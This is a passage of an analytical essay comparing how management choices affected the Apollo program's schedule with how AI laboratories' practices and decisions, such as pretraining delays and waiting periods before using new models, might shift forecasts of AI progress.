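Before Mueller's order, NASA seems to have planned to wait until the seventh Saturn V to fly a crew. Under that plan, it would have flown four more of the rockets without a crew than it did.

The delay depends on when NASA could have flown them. The table shows the delay for three possibilities. Each assumes that the landing still came on the fourth crewed Saturn V flight and that crewed flights were two months apart.

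| Case | Flights without a crew | First crew | Landing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1967 and April 1968 | December 1968 | July 1969 | none |
| Test flights take the launch dates of Apollo 8 to 11 | same two, then four from December 1968 to July 1969 | September 1969 | March 1970 | 8 months |
| Test flights resume once the Apollo 6 repairs are finished | same two, then four from September 1968 to March 1969 | May 1969 | November 1969 | 4 months |
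| Step-by-step flights begin early, with only the first stage live | six from May 1967 to November 1968 | January 1969 | July 1969 | none |

In the eight-month case, NASA misses Kennedy's deadline by about three months, and von Braun is right that it could not have landed in 1969. In the four-month case, NASA meets the deadline with about a month to spare.

In the last case, the time saved could disappear. NASA might have launched the S-IC with dummy upper stages in spring 1967, flown three more rockets at four-month intervals, and then flown another two after any repairs. Grumman would have finished the lander in the meantime. The first crew would have flown in January 1969, and a crew would have tested the lunar module in March, as Apollo 9 did.

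That would have required eight Saturn V launches by March 1969, and NASA made four. Some of the eight would have used dummy stages, but each would still have needed a first stage, a launch pad and a launch crew, and the crew already had trouble preparing two rockets at once. Even the four-month case would have required six launches by then. Mueller's schedule called for the factories to deliver six rockets by August 1967, but they were well behind it. A gain of four to eight months is therefore more likely than none.

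After three or four good flights, managers who wanted to meet the deadline might also have dropped the remaining tests, as they dropped several planned flights after Apollo 8. That would have reduced the delay in any of these cases.

The extra flights would have used up rockets that NASA needed for later missions. NASA had 15 Saturn Vs, and if the first landing had used the tenth, only five would have remained for other landings and for the Skylab space station.

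Skipping those flights also carried a risk. Suppose it raised the chance of a fatal accident by ten percentage points, and an accident would have delayed the program by 20 months, about as long as the first crewed flight was delayed after the fire. The expected delay is then two months, which NASA would have to subtract from the four to eight it gained. The ten points are only an illustration, but the broken fuel lines on Apollo 6 suggest that the real increase was above zero.

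### Before the first launch

The choice of flight tests directly affected only the 20 months after the first Saturn V launch, about a fifth of the eight years. Before that launch, it could affect the schedule only by changing what NASA had to build and finish.

One such effect was to delay the first launch, because all-up testing made it wait for the S-II. Another was to save money and attention. *Command Modules and Program Changes* reports that Marshall expected to save $280 million by ending the Saturn I after its tenth flight. That is more than a third of what NASA spent on the Saturn V in fiscal 1964. Mueller also argued that NASA would be more likely to meet the deadline if it man-rated two rockets instead of three. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months this saved.

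The same history discusses what might have happened if NASA had adopted all-up testing before it signed its main contracts in 1961 and 1962. NASA might not have needed both a Saturn I and a Saturn IB, or two versions of the command module. By late 1963 it had already bought hardware and built launch pads for a long series of tests. An earlier decision could have saved engineers from designing things that NASA did not need for a landing, so it might have been worth more than Mueller's. But it would also have been much riskier, because the first Saturn did not launch until late October 1961.

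### Lunar orbit rendezvous

Engineering informed the choice of route to the Moon but did not settle it. In October 1962, NASA compared lunar orbit rendezvous with Earth orbit rendezvous, in which two Saturn Vs would launch the parts and fuel for one heavier craft. It found both feasible and concluded that its reliability calculations were too uncertain to show which was better. Managers therefore decided largely on time, cost and simplicity.

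NASA's estimates of the time saved grew during 1962. The first figure in the table comes from *Chariots for Apollo* and the rest from documents NASA has reprinted.

| Date | Estimate by | Lead over Earth orbit rendezvous |
|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | NASA's Office of Systems | 6 to 8 months |
| July 1962 | a panel of White House science advisers, citing NASA's schedule | at least 5 months |
| October 1962 | NASA, describing its studies of June | at least 6 to 15 months |
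| October 1962 | NASA, updating those studies | at least 12 months, probably over 18 |

By October NASA was defending its choice against Wiesner, the President's science adviser, so it had a motive to make the advantage look large. It attributed the increase to the work it had done on lunar orbit rendezvous in the meantime. Part of the 18 months was therefore the delay that switching routes would have caused, which would not have arisen if NASA had picked the other route at the start.

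Most of the advantage of lunar orbit rendezvous came from using one rocket per mission instead of the two needed for Earth orbit rendezvous. NASA expected to fly a lunar orbit rendezvous mission every two months and an Earth orbit rendezvous mission every three. The last two flights before the landing were a test in Earth orbit and a rehearsal near the Moon. If these two flights and the landing mission had each taken a month longer, the landing would have come in October 1969. If the factories could deliver only one Saturn V every two months, the three extra rockets, one for each flight, would have added six months and delayed the landing to January 1970, just after the end-of-decade deadline.

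In the same documents, NASA calculated that a lunar orbit rendezvous mission had a 40 percent chance of success and an Earth orbit rendezvous mission 30 percent. On average, the first success would take 2.5 attempts with lunar orbit rendezvous and come three months after the first attempt, compared with 3.3 attempts and seven months for Earth orbit rendezvous. The four-month difference did not matter in the end, because Apollo landed on its first attempt. NASA also admitted that different assumptions could reverse the ranking.

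The science advisers' panel, chaired by the chemist Donald Hornig, preferred Earth orbit rendezvous with a two-man capsule. It pointed out that NASA's comparison held only if rockets were "the pacing item". This was a good objection, since the pacing item turned out to be the lunar module, which NASA needed only because it had chosen lunar orbit rendezvous.

But Earth orbit rendezvous would have needed a landing craft too. The command module, or a smaller version of it, would have had to land on the Moon as well as survive re-entry. NASA thought the pilot would need television cameras to see the ground. Engineers would also have had to develop a tanker and a way to pump fuel between spacecraft in orbit. It is hard to believe that all this would have been ready before March 1969, though nobody designed the alternative in enough detail to be sure.

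A reasonable range for the time saved is 3 to 12 months. The low end counts only the extra time between missions. The high end is NASA's minimum from October 1962, which probably includes some time lost to changing course.

Lunar orbit rendezvous also had an organisational advantage. Houston could build the spacecraft and Huntsville the rocket, with few connections between the two. NASA called this the cleanest management structure of the options. It would have made interfaces easier to control later, but there is no way to quantify the effect.

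### The cost of deciding slowly

NASA could have chosen lunar orbit rendezvous sooner. According to Logsdon, John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, bypassed his managers and wrote to Seamans in May 1961 and again that November to argue for it. NASA announced the decision eight months after the second letter. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Seamans had long preferred lunar orbit rendezvous but would not force it on the centers.

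Choosing the rocket also took time. In July 1961 NASA and the Defense Department began a joint study of large rockets, which stalled in a dispute over solid and liquid fuel. In November, Milton Rosen of NASA headquarters led a separate two-week study that recommended the five-engine first stage NASA built.

Holmes told Kennedy in November 1962 that these delays had held up the rest of the planning. He said NASA could not fit the hundreds of separate schedules together or work out their cost until it knew the size of the rocket and the type of mission.

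If NASA had chosen lunar orbit rendezvous when it received Houbolt's second letter, Grumman might have started work on the lander up to eight months earlier. But the command module was not ready until October 1968, so an earlier lander could have moved the landing up by about five months at most. Since NASA used the wait for the lander to fly Apollo 8, the real gain might have been only a month or two.

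An earlier decision might have helped the command module too. *Command Modules and Program Changes* says that NASA and North American had to delay work on it because they did not know how it would reach the Moon, and that much of the work they had done was no use for lunar orbit rendezvous. In 1963 North American admitted that its first command module for orbital flight was ten months late, and partly blamed NASA's slow decisions and frequent changes. The company had an interest in blaming its customer, and Phillips later found many faults in the company's management. Still, NASA probably caused some of the ten-month delay.

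One benefit of the slow decision was that it gave Houston and Huntsville time to agree. Von Braun came round to lunar orbit rendezvous in June 1962, after his staff had spent months studying the question and both centers had compared the options in detail. Joseph Shea, who ran the comparison for headquarters, thought this agreement did much to unite NASA. If Seamans had imposed the decision in 1961, arguments between the centers might have used up some of the time he gained.

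### What money could have changed

In March 1963 Holmes told Congress that the refusal to ask for extra money had already delayed Gemini and Apollo by four or five months. His estimate is close to the six months that NASA expected to gain from the same funds in 1962. Webb's crash plan was projected to gain a year, at a much higher cost.

Landing a year earlier, in July 1968, would have been very hard. NASA would have needed all its hardware by about March 1968, which would have meant finishing the lunar module a year sooner, the command module seven months sooner and the Saturn V six months sooner. Apollo 6, which revealed the faults in the Saturn V, did not fly until April 1968. Money could have paid for more test stands and extra shifts on all three at once, but Holmes's $400 million would have been a small sum spread across the whole program.

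Less money could have caused a much longer delay. NASA once calculated that spreading its remaining six years of work on human spaceflight over 12 years would raise the total cost by about 30 percent, or $6 billion, which is $1 billion for each year of delay.

Seamans recalls Webb telling congressional committees that even a small budget cut would lose the chance of a landing within the decade. This was an exaggeration, since NASA met the deadline even though its fiscal 1964 budget fell well short of Webb's 1962 plan. But the warning may have prevented further cuts, which could have delayed the landing by more than any test method saved.

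### Why the months do not add up to 98

Subtracting the time that better choices might have saved from the 98 months gives an estimate of how long the hardware itself required. Early funding might have saved up to 12 months, and choosing the route faster might have saved up to five. That leaves 81 months as the shortest realistic time, with a landing in early 1968. Webb's crash plan for a landing in late 1966 implies about 67 months, but it allowed for no serious failures.

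| Factor | Compared with | Effect on the landing date |
|---|---|---|
| All-up testing and the two-success rule | first crew on the seventh Saturn V | 0 to 8 months earlier, most likely 4 to 8 |
| Lunar orbit rendezvous | Earth orbit rendezvous | 3 to 12 months earlier |
| Slow choice of route | choosing it in November 1961 | 0 to 5 months later |
| Systems management | looser control of the same work | unknown |
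| Limited early funding | the extra money that Holmes and others wanted | 0 to 12 months later |
| Technical readiness | the fastest realistic program | required 81 to 98 months |

Two of the management choices shortened the schedule, by three to 20 months in total. Without those choices, Apollo would have taken that much longer than 98 months. The 98 months include delays from slow decisions and limited funding, which NASA might have avoided.

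Even the avoidable delays overlap. Finishing the lunar module five months sooner could have brought the landing forward by up to five months, but doing the same for the command module would have saved no time. Finishing both ten months sooner would have saved less than six months, because the Saturn V was not ready for a crew until September 1968. The figure of 81 months is therefore probably too low, since it assumes that the time saved by money and by faster decisions would not overlap.

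The factors also depended on one another. Generous spending on ground tests helped make the Saturn V reliable enough for all-up testing to work. With less money, NASA might have had a less reliable rocket, and Mueller's order could then have lengthened the schedule instead of shortening it.

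## Which choices by AI laboratories resemble Apollo's?

AI laboratories test ideas on small models before they start a very large pretraining run, much as Apollo's engineers fired engines on the ground before they risked a rocket. They also control changes to a large run, and build data centers while they are still designing the models that will use them. But a laboratory can usually resume a failed run from a saved copy, so testing everything at once is much less risky for it than it was for NASA.

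### From small experiments to release

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During the pretraining run, thousands of chips adjust these numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The laboratory then trains the resulting base version for particular tasks.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes each stage in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which accompanies six models that anyone can download. The table's middle column follows the largest of these models, which has 375 billion parameters.

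| Stage | What the K2 Team did | Where managers can save or lose time |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | trained small models to choose settings and the mix of data | choosing which ideas to test, and when to stop testing |
| Pretraining run | trained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens | finding faults early, and deciding whether to fix them during the run |
| Mid-training | used 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and longer documents | having the data ready |
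| Post-training | rewarded success at tasks and trained on worked examples | doing separate tasks in parallel |
| Release | checked safety and made the model cheaper to run | deciding when the model is good enough |

Post-training took 13.3 days. The team trained five specialist versions of the model, each for a different kind of task such as searching or using software tools, and then merged them in a few minutes. That figure excludes the gaps between stages, when people prepared data, ran tests or waited for computers. Better planning could shorten those gaps, so published training times are weak evidence of how much time better management could save.

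Managers at AI laboratories also have some choice about when to finish. The company Reflection ran its main post-training for four weeks on about 10,500 chips, and according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's improvement with more computing showed no sign of levelling off. A laboratory can release a model that is still improving and sell a better one later, whereas NASA could not send a crew to the Moon with an unfinished lunar module.

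### Small models as ground tests

In 2023 OpenAI showed how much small runs can reveal about a large one. Engineers measure a model's prediction errors with a number called the loss, which falls as the model improves. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted this formula to a series of small models:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is the amount of computing used for training, and a, b and c are constants the engineers estimate from the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows, and c is the lower limit however much computing is used.

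Suppose the floor is 1.0, b is −0.05 and a small run ends with a loss of 1.8. Using 10,000 times as much computing multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10,000^−0.05, or 0.63. The predicted loss is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.63, or about 1.5.

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, using models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and the prediction was accurate. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing. Those predictions were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and warned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

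Newer work has similar strengths and limits. In *ArchSpace* (2026), researchers fixed a formula in advance and used it to predict the losses of models with about a billion parameters. The average error was about 1 percent, even though the models trained on about 13 times as many tokens per parameter as the longest small run of that size. But the settings that gave the lowest loss did not give the highest score on the main set of tests, so a laboratory could predict the loss almost perfectly and still choose the wrong settings.

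The K2 Team used small experiments to decide how many tokens its largest model should process before each parameter update. The team had planned on 67 million. In three small models, halving the equivalent number reduced the training loss by 3 to 5 percent. On text the models had not trained on, however, the loss fell by about 1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the number anyway. The evidence was thin for a setting that would apply to the whole run, but a full-size comparison would have meant training the model twice.

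Small models are weaker evidence than Apollo's ground tests because a laboratory can't run its final model before training it. It has to assume that the pattern in the small models will continue, whereas Rocketdyne could test the same F-1 engines that would later fly. Small runs also use fewer chips and may miss faults that appear only when tens of thousands work together. The N1's builders had a similar problem because they never fired a whole first stage on the ground.

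### Pilots and trial runs

A laboratory can get better evidence by starting a large run, learning from it and stopping it early. *No Second Run* (2026), by the Chinese groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes how a new team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months. The team had the resources for only one full run, on 11.8 trillion tokens. It first started two pilot runs to find problems rather than to predict scores, and stopped them after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

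After 1 trillion tokens, the first pilot averaged 47.8 on 22 tests, the second 52.0 and the main run 56.8. The main run's score was already slightly higher than the second pilot's after 3 trillion tokens, so the changes made after that pilot had saved more than 2 trillion tokens of training. The two pilots used 4 trillion tokens and probably saved at least that much by the end of the main run. But the team changed the data and the settings together, so nobody can tell which changes helped.

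OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 on a much larger scale. In a 2025 podcast, staff said they had begun work about a year before the training run and made several very large trial runs. According to the consultancy Timewell, the staff started from a configuration they knew was stable and checked whether each new technique still helped as the runs grew. This resembled von Braun's rule of adding one major change at a time. The final run used the new techniques together at full scale for the first time, as an all-up flight does.

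OpenAI's staff said they almost always start a training run with many unresolved issues, because waiting for every repair would delay it too long, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the podcast. One bug caused occasional crashes and several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the right answer, a fault in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used software package. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. A speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, another set of notes, put the crashes at one every hundred or every thousand steps. Engineers could easily have dismissed such a rare fault in a short test.

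The same speaker recalled that the estimated time to completion had shifted from "let's say, two years to something tangible" as the team fixed problems. If that is accurate, repairs during the run saved more time than any choice of flight tests did in Apollo. But the speaker was casually recalling a status display, and the two-year figure may never have been a serious forecast.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training lasted between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Including a year of preparation, the project took about 21 months, and training took between a seventh and a quarter of that time. Preparing 20 percent faster might have saved more than two months, while training 20 percent faster would have saved one month at most. But the staff had planned the project around a large new computer cluster that was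 not yet running, and faster preparation would have saved no time if training could not start without it.

### Where the computing money goes

Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest covered experiments, trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

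*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this with the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public.

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

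These shares are rough. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included forecasts for the last months of 2024. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread a $1 billion research cost over several years, and counted it as $2 billion. If the true figure was $1 billion, OpenAI's share rises to 12 percent, which does not change the conclusion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent.

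The comparison was published in 2026 but covers spending from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion total does not separate experiments from final runs.

Apollo had a similar imbalance, since the F-1 did nearly all of its running on test stands. But Rocketdyne was testing one engine design, while much of a laboratory's research is unrelated to its next model. The budgets therefore can't show how much a laboratory spends preparing for a particular run. They also can't show what delays the run, because an experiment that takes little of the budget can delay it if the laboratory needs the results to choose the settings.

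### Freezing the recipe

Laboratories usually call the combination of model design, data and training settings a recipe. They have fixed most of it by the start of the pretraining run, and this version serves as a baseline in the Apollo sense. Reflection tests each proposed change to its recipe on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before using it in the target run.

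The K2 Team separated routine restarts from what it called interventions, in which a person deliberately changed the settings, data or code. Apollo's boards made a similar distinction between replacing a part and changing its design. The team also planned one large change. After 210,000 of the run's 450,000 steps, it switched to a new mix of data and gradually raised the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the model) from near zero so that the model could settle.

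Most interruptions came from sudden jumps in the loss. The team saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and monitoring software restarted the run from a recent copy when the loss stayed too high. If the same problem came back, engineers decided how much further to go back:

1. The loss had been steady at about 0.9, but around step 199,555 it shot up to about 18, so training restarted from step 199,500.
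2. Over ten restarts, the loss jumped again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far.
3. Engineers went back to step 196,000, and the next attempt passed the trouble spot.
4. The loss then jumped near step 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 solved the problem.

The team went back to a copy older than the latest one 40 times. The longest of these returns repeated 4,217 steps, less than 1 percent of the run. By contrast, a failed Saturn V launch would have destroyed the whole rocket.

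Experience with one model did not fully prepare the team for the next. *K2-V2* (2025), the team's paper on an earlier model, shows that most of the jumps came in the first 40 percent of training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the jumps continued throughout training, perhaps because the team kept the learning rate high for longer.

Good records can help engineers find a fault's cause, as they did for NASA. *No Second Run* describes a project with more than 130 versions of its training software and 106 tracked settings. In the second pilot, a few layers of the model were sending far too much work to some of their parts. AI agents searched the records and traced the imbalance to a software change that had interacted badly with other settings. The fault arose where the work of two groups met, like a cable from one NASA center that did not fit another center's rocket. For faults in the training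 data, agents also proposed repairs, but people decided which faults to investigate first and approved each repair.

The team resolved five such faults in about a month and believes similar ones can take months without these records. It had no comparable project without the records, so its evidence is anecdotal, like Mueller's recollection that Apollo's hardware almost always fitted together.

### Building the data center first

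AI laboratories have to order data centers before they finish designing the models that will use them, because data centers take so long to build. NASA similarly announced the purchase of land for its launch site months before it approved the Saturn V.

Recent projects have very different schedules:

- In Texas, Giga Energy began a 60-megawatt site in July 2026 and aims to have it ready in spring 2027. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, the target is less than eight months of building, under half the usual time.
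- Also in Texas, Galaxy Digital registered a $1.3 billion building on 23 November 2026 and expects to finish it in June 2028, about 19 months later, Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) reports.
- In China, an 800-megawatt campus delivered its first 120 megawatts within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

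The two Texas dates are only planned, and the builders may miss them. The Chinese campus shows that part of a large site can open in a year, though the rest takes longer. Local opposition can also cause delays that laboratories cannot control. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction in November 2026, along with eight projects that opponents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped.

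Starting a data center early is less risky than starting the S-II early was, because the same chips can train many different models. A company can also rent out capacity it doesn't need, as SpaceX has done to Anthropic and Google. But capacity that arrives late or is split between sites can still create extra work for engineers. OpenAI could not get enough computing for GPT-4.5 in one cluster, so its engineers had to make several clusters train the model together.

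### Reorganisations

There is little evidence on whether reorganising a laboratory speeds up its work. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined laboratory released its first Gemini models that December. The dates don't show what the merger contributed, because nobody knows when the separate laboratories would have released something comparable.

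The model the new team built in three months is better documented, but it shows only that a new group can work quickly. The team also drew on years of published research and used AI agents for much of the work.

Changing a laboratory's priorities may affect its schedule more than changing its organisation chart. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company's focus on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, helped explain the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. This is one manager's explanation, but moving people and chips to one kind of model could plausibly have delayed the other.

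### Saved copies, rivals and an undefined goal

A laboratory that has a working saved copy of its model loses little work to a technical failure. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a training run in which the latest copy of a 120-billion-parameter model was corrupted, so the engineers resumed from one made 100 steps earlier. With a rocket, they would have needed another vehicle. This is why OpenAI could reasonably start a run with known bugs, while NASA had to fix every fault it found before launch. A saved copy helps much less if the design or the data was wrong from the start, because the laboratory may have to repeat most of the run.

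Competition also changes the effect of a delay. NASA had one lunar program, so a late lander would delay the American landing. If an AI company loses three months, another may release a similar model first. Companies can also copy what works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. Such copying should let a company behind the leaders skip some experiments. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

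The biggest difference is that Apollo's managers knew what they were building. By July 1962 they had chosen the route and the main vehicles, so they could list the remaining tasks and look for the critical path. A laboratory can do this for its next model, but there is no agreed design for the advanced AI that the laboratories eventually hope to build. Even plans for the next model can change. OpenAI had used about 100 times more computing for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, after choosing to put more effort into post-training. Lenfle and Loch's advice to try several designs in parallel suits this situation better than Phillips's design freezes.

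## How far could management choices move AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The managers of one laboratory can probably move that date by only days or weeks. Limits on every leading company might delay it by about a year, and a national program on Apollo's scale might bring it forward by one or two years. These figures come from models with many guessed inputs, and they leave out the time people would need to put the new abilities to use.

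### The six-week delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, and announced that pretraining would start in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend), and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models to alignment and related work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026)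 reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

The next day the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a much smaller number. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

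The gap exists mainly because the estimate assumes Anthropic's other research continues. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning is a second stage of training, so Anthropic can use it to keep improving existing models while the pretraining run waits. Its researchers can also keep looking for better training methods to use in January.

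Anthropic's permanent loss is mostly the help that the new model would have given its researchers. If the new model would make them 6 percent faster than the old one does, getting it 42 days late would lose them 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. This calculation is an illustration, not the group's own, but it shows how a six-week delay can set progress back by only a few days.

The illustration also assumes that later models stay on schedule. If each model needed results from the one before it, every later run would also start six weeks late, and dangerous capabilities would arrive nearly six weeks later. In Apollo's terms, the group's estimate implies that this pretraining run is mostly not on the critical path.

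Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the real delay would be less than six weeks. Another replied that if the delay were a pretence, an employee would probably expose it.

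### Why a two-week wait may matter more

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model for research on the next one. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that even the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, would slow AI progress more than the six-week pretraining delay, because it applies to every new model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians.

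| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows from left to right, presumably because using older tools slows research more once AI does most of it. The delay is still only months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also lean high, since they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model.

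### Inside the forecasting model

All of these estimates depend on how the model turns people and computing power into progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three inputs to better AI software:

- coding labour, from people or AI, which turns ideas into experiments
- computing power to run the experiments
- "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

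Better software then combines with larger training runs to produce more capable models. First AI automates coding, which speeds up experiments. Later it also matches the research taste of the best human researchers and can do all of AI research. After that, AI improves itself, at a pace that depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the group's simulations, the step to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until companies have more computing power.

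Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's group originally used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete to forecast when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the three preferred a newer method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They estimate how long the extra speed takes to double. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, so one doubling makes them 2 times as fast and another makes them 3 times as fast.

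Adding people brings diminishing returns in two ways. First, people get in one another's way, and the model counts four times as many programmers as the same team working only twice as fast. Second, the extra programmers have to share the same chips. A simple formula can show both effects. Set today's labour and computing power to 1, and let:

experiments = 2 ÷ (1/computing + 1/labour)

Labour here is the square root of the number of people. The group uses a formula of this general type, but the equal weights are only for illustration.

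| People | Computing power | Labour | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hundredth | same | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| half | same | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| same | same | 1 | 1 |
| double | same | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| same | double | 1 | 1.33 |
| 100 times | same | 10 | 1.82 |

Doubling the staff adds 17 percent, half as much as doubling the chips. No matter how many people the company hires, it can't run twice as many experiments without more computing power.

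The formula can also roughly estimate how much Anthropic's staff moves slow its progress. If the 100 people made up a tenth of those improving its models, their departure would cut experiments by about 2.6 percent. Over a year, Anthropic would lose nine or ten days of progress, more than Lifland estimates it loses from the pretraining delay.

Research taste affects how much a company learns from each experiment. The group's model assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median learns about 3.7 times as much per experiment as the median researcher. If that is even roughly right, managers gain far more by letting the researchers with the best taste choose the experiments than by hiring more people to run them.

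The group says that only some of its inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Lifland's own median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI to automate all of AI research, a harder task, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This revision of about five years is larger than any delay in the table above. The estimated delays may still be more reliable than the dates, because an error that shifts the normal and delayed forecasts equally doesn't change the difference between them.

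### Does computing power set the pace?

If chips are the only real limit, managers can do little except buy more of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a forecast on this idea. It assumes that AI's ability depends on training computing multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve according to:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

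E is the computing power spent on experiments, and λ measures how much it helps. The larger β is, the more quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The model does not include the number of researchers. In steady growth, the level of algorithms, A, grows λ/β times as fast as E. If λ and β are equal and the growth of computing power slows by half, progress in algorithms eventually slows by half too.

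But the paper assumes this result without testing it. It leaves out researchers mainly because the omission is plausible and simplifies the equations.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, offers a way to test the assumption. It compares two imaginary companies that use the same total computing power to improve their AI. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100 chips (a type of Nvidia processor) and a year. SlowCorp has 800 people, 500 million chips and a week. If computing power alone mattered, SlowCorp would make as much progress in its week as NormalCorp would in its year.

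That is hard to believe. SlowCorp's people would barely have time to write the code for their first experiments, let alone learn from the results and plan better ones. By the formula above, SlowCorp's week produces only about six days' worth of NormalCorp's experiments. People's time clearly matters, and so does how managers use it.

Greenblatt and Lifland then imagined AutomatedCorp, which has the same computing power as NormalCorp but 200,000 AI workers, each 50 times as fast as a person and as good as the best human researchers. They argued that anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little faster, needs to explain the asymmetry.

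A shortage of chips could explain how SlowCorp can be very slow without AutomatedCorp being very fast, since in the formula AutomatedCorp runs just under twice as many experiments as NormalCorp. But this works only if today's laboratories already have nearly as many people as their chips can keep busy, which would be a coincidence. It also leaves out the AI workers' better choice of experiments.

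Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. For the formula to produce that speed-up, AI would have to do the work of a staff 32 times as large. More likely, chips limit research less than the formula assumes, or AI is also helping people choose better experiments. But METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were as low as 1.3 times, and the formula could then explain AI's share with a staff less than three times as large.

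Even if computing power did set the pace, managers decide how to divide it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts the share of computing power it spends on making models more capable from 64 to 19 percent, and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping this kind of research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself) by a year.

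### A national project

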